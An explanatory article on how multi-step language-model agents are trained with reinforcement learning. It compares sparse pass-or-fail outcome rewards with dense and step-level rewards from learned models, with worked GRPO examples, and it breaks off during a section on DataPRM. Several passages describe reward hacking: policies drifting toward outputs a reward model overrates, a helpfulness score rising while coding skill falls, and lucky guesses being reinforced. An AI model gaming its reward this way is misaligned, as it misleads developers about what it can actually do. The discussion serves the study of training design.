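# Dense model-based rewards and sparse outcome rewards in reinforcement learning for multi-step language-model agents

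## How a language-model agent is trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system repeatedly attempts a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models first used this method to make models give single answers that people prefer. They now also use it to train models to carry out long tasks with tools, such as researching a question on the web or repairing a program.

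For many multi-step tasks, checking the result is much easier than checking the work that led to it. The usual reward is therefore a single number at the end, 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not. Some researchers think this discards most of what an agent could learn from a long attempt, so they add a score from a second model that reads the whole attempt. Others keep only the 1 or 0, because agents can learn to get high scores from a trained model without solving the task. Whether a more informative reward helps is easily confused with whether a reward from a trained model helps, but a reward can be more informative without a second model. For example, an agent could earn 0.7 for writing a program that passes seven of its ten tests.

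### A task and its trajectory

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by alternating its own text with tool calls and their results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's output into ordinary text, which changes nothing outside the model, and actions, which fetch information or alter the environment. The model produces actions by writing too, giving a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. The surrounding software, called the harness in *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

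*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reprints a question from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent must find the explosive force, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, of a catastrophe that was the subject of a Phys.org article published on 15 July 2008. It must then find the US nuclear test with the same yield and answer with only the last word of the test's name. A careful agent might make about ten tool calls. It would search for the article and open it, do the same for the Britannica entry, and then use half a dozen searches and page visits to compare the yields of US tests. The catastrophe is the Tunguska explosion of 1908, and the answer is "Bravo", from Castle Bravo.

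A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, the tool results and the final answer. In a short, failed trajectory printed by Fan and colleagues, the agent searches for the Britannica entry on the Tunguska explosion. One snippet in the results gives the yield as 15 megatons and another as 3.5 to 5. The agent settles on 5 and searches for American tests of that size. It then writes that the Britannica entry supports the figure, though it never opened the entry, and answers "Cannikin", the name of a five-megaton test. Opening the entry could have corrected the mistake, since Britannica gives a yield of as much as 15 megatons and the agent's second search had already returned Castle Bravo's yield of 14.8 megatons.

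The model being trained is also called the policy, a term that emphasises its role as a probability distribution. Given everything in the trajectory so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token at random from that distribution. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ. For example, one may stop at the snippet and the other may open the encyclopaedia. Reinforcement learning depends on these differences because it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some attempt.

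### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good trajectories and train the model to predict them token by token. Without this step, a model that has not practiced with a set of tools will make many malformed or pointless calls, and it may never succeed and so have no successes to learn from. To train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, Fan and colleagues drew 100,000 questions at random from a pool of 709,000 and ran a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on them with six tools (web search, a page reader, a Python interpreter, a file reader, an image describer and an audio transcriber). They then trained Qwen3-8B on the 55,600 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. They filtered only on the answer, so trajectories that reached it by luck could be included.

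In the second stage, the model makes its own attempts and learns from their rewards. This way it can find methods that no example contained, whereas imitation alone limits it to the quality of its examples. Fan and colleagues trained a model this way for 300 steps, with eight attempts per question and at most thirteen agent steps per attempt.

Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, the company added a small round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

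### Where the reward comes from

The older source of rewards for language models is a reward model, a model trained or prompted to judge another model's output and return a score. Reward models grew out of learning from human preferences, since nobody can write a formula for helpfulness but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In the standard method, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give scores whose differences predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b as σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that annotators would pick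 a about 73% of the time. The language model then trains on scores from the reward model, which can judge far more answers than people could read. But the scores are estimates from limited data, and under long training the language model tends to drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better.

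A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check. DeepSeek used such checks throughout R1-Zero's training. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and programs had to pass a set of test cases. Responses that kept their reasoning inside designated tags earned a further reward, which had equal weight. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

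DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. They did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, which they had no rules to score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because more steps could lead to hacking. A graph in the report shows one case of hacking, in which the helpfulness model's score rises while performance on competitive programming problems falls. That model learned to judge the helpfulness of general answers, so the case is weaker evidence about models built to judge reasoning or tool use.

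R1's success made the rule-based recipe standard. Shen and colleagues describe rule-based checks as the default choice for mathematical reasoning, and some later work simplified the recipe further. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. The recipe needed little change for agents, because a program can compare the last word of an answer with "Bravo" no matter how many web pages the agent read first. But it needs tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

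For an agent, a reward of this kind is normally also an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on how the task ended. It is sparse because it is zero at every step except the last, where it takes one of two values.

### From rewards to a better policy: GRPO

Most of the work on agents discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, to turn these numbers into changes in the model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a text, and measures the policy's choices against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares several attempts at the same question with one another, which mainly saves memory, computation and tuning. In a comparison on mathematics problems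 in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

One round of GRPO begins with a question, which the current policy attempts n times. These n attempts form a group. Fan and colleagues use groups of 8, DeepSeek used 16 for R1, and Shao and colleagues used 64. Each attempt receives a reward R, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

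A = (R − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards within the group. The advantage measures how many standard deviations an attempt's reward is above or below that average.

Suppose that two of eight attempts at the Tunguska question succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.) The eight advantages add up to zero. Rarer results get larger advantages, positive or negative. A lone success among eight would get +2.65, and a lone failure −2.65. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no learning signal.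 The next section discusses this problem.

The algorithm then applies each trajectory's advantage to every token that the agent wrote in it. A positive advantage raises the probabilities of those tokens, and a negative one lowers them. If the failed attempt described above is one of the six failures, its sensible first search and its unfounded jump to five megatons both get an advantage of −0.58. The tool results come from the search engine rather than the policy, so the training calculation has to leave them out, as Shen and colleagues explain.

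Two devices keep the policy from changing too much. The first, clipping, limits what one batch of attempts can do. Attempts are expensive, so developers often make several small updates from the same batch, and after the first of these the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio r between its probability now and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

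min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds r within the stated bounds. With ε at 0.2, say, a token that had probability 0.10 and belongs to a successful attempt gains from a rise to 0.12, and beyond that point the formula offers no reason to raise it further. A token from a failed attempt has the same kind of floor at 0.08. Developers disagree about how tight the bounds should be. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which is very loose, and reported that low values cut off learning for many tokens while high ones can make training unstable.

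The second device is a penalty on how far the policy drifts over the whole of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when they agree exactly. GRPO computes it between the policy and a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of reinforcement learning, and subtracts it, multiplied by a small constant β, from the quantity it maximises. The policy can still move away from the reference, but only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move much further from its starting point. Others, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using agent for mathematics, drop the penalty so that the policy explores more.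 Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward, because the KL penalty is also the standard guard against the policy drifting towards outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately.

GRPO's advantage formula works with fractional rewards such as 0.63 as well as with 1 or 0, and the reward can come from a learned model or a rule. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with a learned reward model on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

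## Why a single pass-or-fail reward gives little to learn from

Researchers often blame the difficulty of training agents on sparse rewards, a term that covers three separate problems. When all the attempts in a group get the same result, GRPO learns nothing from them. When the results differ, every step of an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. And a reward with only two values cannot distinguish a near miss from nonsense. Fixing one problem may not fix another. For instance, giving a program 0.7 for passing seven of its ten tests separates near misses from nonsense but still gives every step the same credit.

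### When a whole group gets the same result

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts in a group succeed with probability p^n, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that GRPO can learn from, is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) uses this formula to explain why training stalls on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that the group contains both successes and failures. With 32 attempts, that chance is 81%.

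| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |

The rows for 5% and 95% are identical because a task the agent nearly always solves is as uninformative as one it nearly always fails. The problem therefore appears early in training on hard tasks, and again later, once the agent has mastered most of the other tasks. A group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails still affects the policy a little if the developers use a KL penalty, which does not depend on the rewards.

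Solving the formula for n shows that, when p is small, a group needs about ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) attempts to have a chance τ of being mixed. An 80% chance requires 32 attempts at a success rate of 5% and about 160 at 1%, and no number of attempts is enough if the agent never succeeds. Pu and colleagues call this a rough guide, partly because developers have to estimate p from a small trial. Using the average success rate across tasks can also be misleading. If half the tasks in a set are impossible for the agent and it solves the rest 10% of the time, its average success rate is 5%, but only 48% of groups of 32 will be mixed.

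Larger groups don't produce more successes for the same number of attempts. At a 5% success rate, 32 attempts yield 1.6 successes on average, whether they form one group of 32 on a single task or four groups of 8 on different tasks. A larger group makes it more likely that a particular task gives the agent something to learn from, and it changes how much weight a single success receives.

That weight follows from the advantage formula. If k of n attempts succeed, the mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n, so each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(n − k)). When only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1) and each failure's is −1/√(n − 1), so the success has the same total weight as all the failures combined. The two values are +2.65 and −0.38 in a group of 8, and +5.57 and −0.18 in a group of 32.

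On hard tasks, a mixed group often contains only one success. At a success rate of 5%, this is true of 83% of mixed groups of 8, so the agent learns about such a task mostly by comparing one lucky attempt with seven failures. In groups of 32, the share falls to 40%, but each lone success has about twice the weight. The advantages still add up to zero, so lone successes make training erratic rather than pushing it consistently in the wrong direction. Pu and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier researchers found hard tasks harmful and removed them from training.

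### The same credit for every step

If some attempts pass and others fail, the rewards show which ones passed but not why, and GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, even when there are many steps. When Pu and colleagues trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, the average attempt had 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens.

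*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this kind of task. A user asks the agent to remove a song from every playlist. The agent has already seen that two playlists contain the song, but its code stores only one playlist per song, so it deletes the song from that playlist and misses the other. If the attempt fails for this reason, GRPO gives every step the same negative advantage, which makes the correct deletion and the sensible steps before it less likely, along with the faulty line of code. When an attempt succeeds, GRPO makes every step more likely, including a pointless search or a mistake that the agent later repaired.

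These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose an agent opens a source page half the time, and this raises its chance of success from 20% to 30%. The overall success rate is 25%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.433. Attempts in which the agent opened the page have an average advantage of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +0.12, and the others average about −0.12. On average, then, GRPO makes the agent more likely to open the page. But each individual attempt has an advantage of +1.73 or −0.58, which is much larger in size than the average of 0.12. The agent would need about 300 attempts before the gap between the two success rates was twice its standard error. A long trajectory contains dozens of such choices, and they all share the same result.

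Giving every step the same credit makes learning noisy, but it doesn't systematically reward the wrong steps. With enough attempts, training will eventually separate useful steps from useless ones. For agents this can take a lot of time and computation, because one attempt may involve dozens of tool calls.

Steps with equal advantages also don't change the model equally. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected squared size of the update to the model's raw scores for the next token is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, but only about 0.02 when one of them has a 99% probability. The scores therefore change much more at the uncertain choice, whether or not it mattered to the outcome. Wang and colleagues consider this a problem because it slows the reinforcement of confident, correct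 steps and amplifies noise from uncertain ones. The slow reinforcement seems less serious to me than the noise, since a token at 99% has little room to rise.

### Near misses and lucky successes

A reward with two values also gives very different attempts the same score. Under the strict rule in Pu and colleagues' experiments, a program that passes nine of its ten tests earns 0, and so does one that crashes immediately. The agent that answered "Cannikin" to the Tunguska question had identified the right event but got its yield wrong, and it earns no more than an agent that gave up after one search.

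A correct guess also earns the same reward as a sound solution. An agent that guesses "Bravo", the best-known American test, gets the same reward as one that checked every yield. This matters most on hard tasks, where sound solutions are rare. If an agent solves a task properly in 2% of its attempts and guesses correctly in another 3%, 60% of the attempts that GRPO reinforces are guesses.

Coarse grading is also one cause of uninformative groups. Eight failed programs that pass between zero and nine tests all earn 0 under the strict rule, but a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would rank them. That ranking may be wrong because, as Pu and colleagues point out, a program can pass some tests with an approach that will never pass them all.

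### How much information a result carries

Information theory puts a limit on what an algorithm can learn from one result. The average information in a pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail reward is highest, at one bit per attempt, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. Most of the information comes from the rarer result. At a 5% success rate, a success gives 4.3 bits and a failure gives 0.07.

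*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applies this limit to training and finds that k attempts at one prompt provide at most k bits of useful information. Eight attempts at a success rate of 5% provide about 2.3 bits. GRPO uses even less, because eight failures in a row leave the policy unchanged even though they are evidence that the task is hard.

A finer-grained reward can carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and that 1,024 tokens of written feedback can carry about 17,600. But these figures count all the variation a signal can have, including variation unrelated to the task. A random number from 1 to 10 also carries 3.3 bits, but it provides no information about the attempt. A learned score from 1 to 10 is therefore better than a pass-or-fail result only if it reflects real differences between attempts.

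Learning from a pass-or-fail reward is not necessarily slow, even though each reward carries few bits of information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues that imitation gives a model far more information per example, but that much of it concerns details irrelevant to the task, such as phrasing. With a reward, only the features that matter correlate with the result, so training can separate them from the rest by averaging over attempts.

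### Whether outcomes alone are harder to learn from in principle

Some of these defects come from GRPO rather than from the reward. GRPO does not identify which steps caused a success, and a better algorithm might do so from the same results. Researchers examine this possibility by using statistical theory to calculate how many trajectories any algorithm would need.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare process supervision, where the learner sees the reward of each step, with outcome supervision, where it sees only the total. The learner works from a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier policy produced. They prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the right situations.

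Their method recovers the missing step rewards. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then fills in the estimated step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

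Here H is the number of steps, N the number of trajectories, M the number of candidate reward functions, δ the allowed probability of failure, and C a measure of coverage. The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with H³ × C, which is fast but far slower than exponential growth.

This is surprising because it seems that an estimate could overrate one step, underrate another, and still get every total right. The proof relies on different trajectories passing through the same situation. If the estimate were badly wrong about what came before that situation, combining different beginnings with different endings would make some of its totals wrong, so errors can cancel in a few trajectories but not in all of them.

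In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that a learner given only the total reward for each trajectory needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best total, where H is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding lower bound for process supervision, which gives a reward at each step, is H³/ε². Ignoring constants, a 40-step task would need about 40 times as many trajectories with only the total reward as with process supervision. The gap remains even in a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in the environment, so it comes from compressing many rewards into one number.

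### Whether agents meet the coverage condition

Coverage compares how often a better policy would take an action in a given situation with how often that action appears in the data. For example, a task might have 30 decision points in a fixed order, with two possible actions at each. The old policy chooses at random, and the better one always chooses correctly. The better policy takes each correct action twice as often as the old one, so C is 2, but it produces the complete correct path 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as often. The theorem depends on the ratio for each action rather than the ratio for the whole path, because the learner can combine good decisions from different attempts.

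This only works if different attempts reach the same situation. For a language model, the situation is normally all the text so far, so once two attempts differ by a single word, they never share a situation again. Covering every situation then means covering every complete trajectory, and C can grow exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for the usual token-by-token treatment of language models, where their theorem still holds but may require an impossibly large number of trajectories.

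A coarser description of the situation might help. Two agents that delete the same song leave the music app in the same state, even if they wrote different text along the way. In a small set of apps, many attempts may reach the same states. In web research, an agent's progress is mostly what it has read and concluded, so shared states are harder to define. Zhong and colleagues note that shared states can become rare in open-ended tasks, which weakens the methods that depend on them.

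The theorem also uses step rewards in a different sense from the one agent developers usually intend. In the theorem, a step's reward is part of the total the learner is trained to maximise. If an agent earns 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, its true step rewards are zero until the end, so revealing them would add nothing. Developers usually mean a judgement of whether a step was useful, and the theorem does not compare such judgements with outcome rewards.

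Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from weak algorithms. That is plausible for GRPO, which does not estimate each step's contribution. Their result also shows that a learned step-level reward can be a way to extract more from the outcomes developers already have, and need not contain new information.

### Results that favour step-level feedback

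Ren and Xie prove, however, that when success requires all H steps to be right, a learner may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H, even with good coverage and a fully predictable environment. A combination lock with two buttons at each position shows why. Someone who presses buttons at random opens a 20-position lock about once in a million attempts, and a failed attempt doesn't show which presses were wrong. If the lock marked each press as right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

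In many agent tasks, as with the lock, one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. But trained agents don't choose actions at random. An agent that gets each of 40 steps right 93% of the time completes the task in about 5% of its attempts, so it will see a success fairly soon. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the lock doesn't allow. The exponential bound describes an extreme case of the uninformative-group problem, and pretraining and fine-tuning reduce that problem by raising the initial success rate.

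Outcome rewards can be hard to learn from even when tasks are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data, as agents do under GRPO. It finds that outcomes are nearly as useful as step rewards when coverage is good. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which they are far less useful. If d is the number of features that determine the reward, a learner can succeed in about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but needs a number that grows exponentially with d when it sees only outcomes. The learner is then searching for something like a small hill on a flat plain. The example is artificial, but it shows that the two kinds of feedback are not equivalent in general.

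Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to the outcomes seen so far, then letting the policy explore according to that model, never succeeds in the worst case. The model's errors can keep the policy in places where it collects no data that would correct them. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future values together.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers how later events obscure the effect of an early step. An agent may recover from a bad early step or waste a good one, so the two kinds of step become harder to tell apart by the final result. If each further step preserves a fraction η of the statistical difference between them, the number of results needed to detect that difference grows as (1/η)^(H − t) for step t of H. In one of Emadi's examples, a million results are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but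 only up to about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of results at η = 0.9 extends the range by fewer than seven steps.

This argument assumes that η is below 1 at every step. The decay need not occur if early choices have lasting and distinct effects. It also matters less for training than it might seem, because improving a step that has almost no effect on the success rate would gain little, at least while the agent's later behaviour stays the same. The exception is an early mistake that makes success impossible but goes unnoticed because the later steps usually fail anyway. Once those later steps improve, the early mistake noticeably lowers the success rate.

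*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies learning from examples rather than rewards, and compares learners given only final outputs with learners given the whole chain of reasoning. With only final outputs, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the chain, or more slowly, depending on the problem. With complete chains, it does not depend on length. This supports starting with good trajectories, as developers do in supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence for scoring each step, because a score rates the step the learner took without showing it the correct one.

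Outcomes can still teach a model about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that learn to predict whether reasoning reached a correct result. If the result depends closely on whether each step is valid, a model that predicts it accurately must have learned something about the steps. This argument fails if the model can use a shortcut, such as recognising that an answer looks implausible. It also fails if steps and results are only loosely connected, as when an agent often recovers from its errors or guesses correctly.

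None of these theorems covers an agent that trains on its own long trajectories, starts with considerable skill and receives a single pass-or-fail result. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes the question of when binary rewards are statistically sufficient and when richer supervision is necessary.

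## What "dense" means: graded scores, step scores and written criticism

A dense reward carries more information than a single 1 or 0 at the end of a task, but researchers use "dense" for several different changes that don't all solve the same problem. A reward can take two values or many, arrive once at the end or after every step, and come from a rule or a learned model. The feedback can also be a number or text. Developers can make each of these choices more or less independently.

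| Feedback | Values | Timing | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all unit tests pass | two | end | rule | number |
| Fraction of unit tests passed | graded | end | rule | number |
| Fixed penalty for each command that crashes | two | every step | rule | number |
| Holistic score | graded | end | learned model | number |
| Step-level reward model | usually graded | every step | learned model | number |
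| Written critique | no scale | end or every step | usually a learned model | text |

A numerical reward becomes denser only if it can take more values or is given at more points in the task. Its source, such as a fixed rule or a learned model, affects its cost and how far developers can trust it. An experiment that replaces a pass-or-fail check with a learned model's score for the whole attempt changes both the range of values and the source, so researchers cannot tell which change helped. They could find out by also testing a graded rule, such as the fraction of tests passed.

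### What a holistic score repairs

A holistic score is dense in value but not in time, because it can take many values but is given only once per attempt. Suppose that eight attempts at a task all fail, and a reward model gives them scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best attempt an advantage of +2.33 and the two worst −1.00. A pass-or-fail reward would have given all eight an advantage of zero. The holistic score therefore provides a learning signal even when every attempt fails, and it ranks a near miss above nonsense.

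It does not fix the third problem, because every token of the best attempt still gets the same advantage, +2.33, including the tokens of whichever step made the attempt fail.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between scores tenfold would leave the advantages unchanged. Slight chance differences between the scores of eight equally bad failures therefore move the policy as much as real differences would.

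### Three trajectories

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the Tunguska question. In the first, it does everything correctly until the end, identifying Castle Bravo, but then answers "Castle" instead of the last word of the name. In the second, it makes a single search and guesses "Bravo". In the third, it spends six tool calls on the wrong catastrophe, notices that the dates don't fit, starts again and reaches "Bravo" with good evidence. A reward model that grades the quality of the work might score them 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6.

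| Trajectory | Result | Advantage from the result | Holistic score | Advantage from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only at the last step | 0 | −1.41 | 0.7 | +0.98 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | +0.71 | 0.3 | −1.37 |
| Succeeds after a long detour | 1 | +0.71 | 0.6 | +0.39 |

The holistic score discourages the guess and gives the near miss some credit. But the wrong final word also gets +0.98, and the six wasted calls get the same +0.39 as the step where the agent noticed its mistake.

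Step scores could separate these cases. They could reward the research in the near miss and penalise its last word, or penalise the start of the detour and reward the return from it. But if a step's score is the chance of success after that step, the guess gets the highest score, because an agent that has just given the right answer is certain to succeed. To penalise the guess, the score has to reflect whether the evidence supports the answer.

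### Promise and progress

Researchers usually call a step-level reward model a process reward model. In mathematics, such a model can score each step for correctness. This works less well for agents, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often just go back. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates two other quantities.

Promise is the reward the agent can expect at the end if it takes a particular action and then continues with its current policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is simply its chance of success. Progress is the change in promise from one step to the next:

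progress at step t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

Here Q is promise, s is the situation and a is the action. The formula assumes that the environment has no randomness and gives no reward before the end. If the chance of success is 30% after the agent finds the right article and 50% after it then opens the encyclopaedia entry, the second step's progress is 0.2.

Over a whole trajectory, the changes add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start. If that chance was 25%, the guess and the detour both have total progress of +0.75, and the near miss has −0.25. Exact progress scores thus help with flat credit by redistributing credit within a trajectory, but a lucky guess still gets the same total as any other success from the same starting point.

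The reward model is trained to minimise the squared errors of its promise and progress estimates, weighted equally. The progress term penalises errors in promise that differ between neighbouring steps, which make a step look better or worse than it was. It would be redundant if the promise estimates were perfect. Removing it lowered performance in Xi and colleagues' tests. They illustrate the need for the term with an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. A model that scored nearness to the goal might mark this step down, but an accurate estimate of promise would not.

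Training needs a target for every step. The usual Monte Carlo method restarts the agent after each step, runs it to the end many times, and labels the step 1 if any run succeeds. With the 16 runs that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, a step that leaves a 10% chance of success is labeled 1 about 81% of the time, so the label shows that success is still possible but not that it is likely.

Their own method records 16 complete attempts per task and needs no restarts. It uses temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique in which the target for the last step is the actual result and the targets for earlier steps draw on the model's current predictions for later ones. The Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. It also did slightly worse. When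 the reward model chose the best of 64 attempts on WebShop, the success rate was 72.0% with Monte Carlo labels and 74.0% with temporal-difference labels, a difference of two tasks out of 100.

AgentPRM did best at guiding a search, in which the agent proposes several actions at each step and the reward model's scores determine which to pursue. With the widest search and a three-billion-parameter agent, the success rate on WebShop was 76.0% with AgentPRM and 54.5% with a reward model trained on promise alone. These tests measure how well a reward model ranks actions, without training the agent on its scores. Xi and colleagues also trained agents with PPO and found that AgentPRM gave steadier and better results than other reward models. Because this comparison was among learned models, it doesn't show whether any of them beats the environment's own reward.

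*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier framework, also called AgentPRM. Small models trained with it outperformed GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

### Step scores from comparisons of whole trajectories

A reward model can also learn step scores from nothing more than which of two trajectories was better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, do this with a method called iStar. They take a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and train a second language model to raise the probability of the success relative to the failure. The score of a step is

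r = β × log( probability under the second model / probability under the old policy )

where β is a constant and the probabilities are those of everything the agent wrote at that step. A step that the second model finds twice as likely as the old policy did gets +0.69β, and one that it finds half as likely gets −0.69β. The sum of a trajectory's step scores takes the place of R in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the second model learns to give successes higher totals than failures. It continues to train alongside the agent, on the agent's latest attempts.

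The comparisons constrain only the totals. How the model divides a total among the steps depends on patterns across many trajectories, so the step scores are inferred from outcomes, not checked directly. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists the lack of an explicit reward model as an advantage of iStar, but iStar does need a second network.

For each step, iStar adds an advantage based on the step scores to the usual outcome-based advantage. Liu and colleagues compared this with simpler designs on WebShop, which comes close to separating the benefit of the learned scores from the benefit of applying them step by step. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that measures each attempt against the average of the others. With outcome rewards alone, the agent succeeded on 76.6% of tasks. Adding the learned scores to each attempt's outcome reward, so that all its tokens still shared one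 advantage, raised this to 81.3%. Keeping a separate advantage for each step raised it to 89.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In repeated runs, the full method's success rate varied by about 2.8 points, so the gain from applying the scores step by step is more convincing than the smaller gain from adding them to the outcome reward.

Scoring more often did not always improve results. When the researchers scored every token instead of every step, success fell back to 82.0%, a drop they attribute to noise.

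The same experiment on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, gives some evidence about whether the source of the reward matters. Using the puzzle's built-in rule-based step rewards raised success from 85.9% to 87.5%, while learned step scores raised it to 93.0%. The learned reward therefore beat a rule with the same timing, but the rule was a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues describe it as a set of step penalties, and penalizing moves is a poor way to identify good ones.

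iStar was also tested on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations in which GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, iStar raised one model's score from 6.68 to 7.16. The paper reports this as a 48% improvement, but it is about 7%.

### Training data-analysis agents with DataPRM

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that analyse data by writing code. General-purpose reward models missed these agents' silent errors, where the code runs normally but the result is wrong. For example, an agent might report that it has drawn a buffer zone on a map when the zone is missing. The models also penalised useful failures, such as when an agent guesses a column name and learns from the error that the column doesn't exist.

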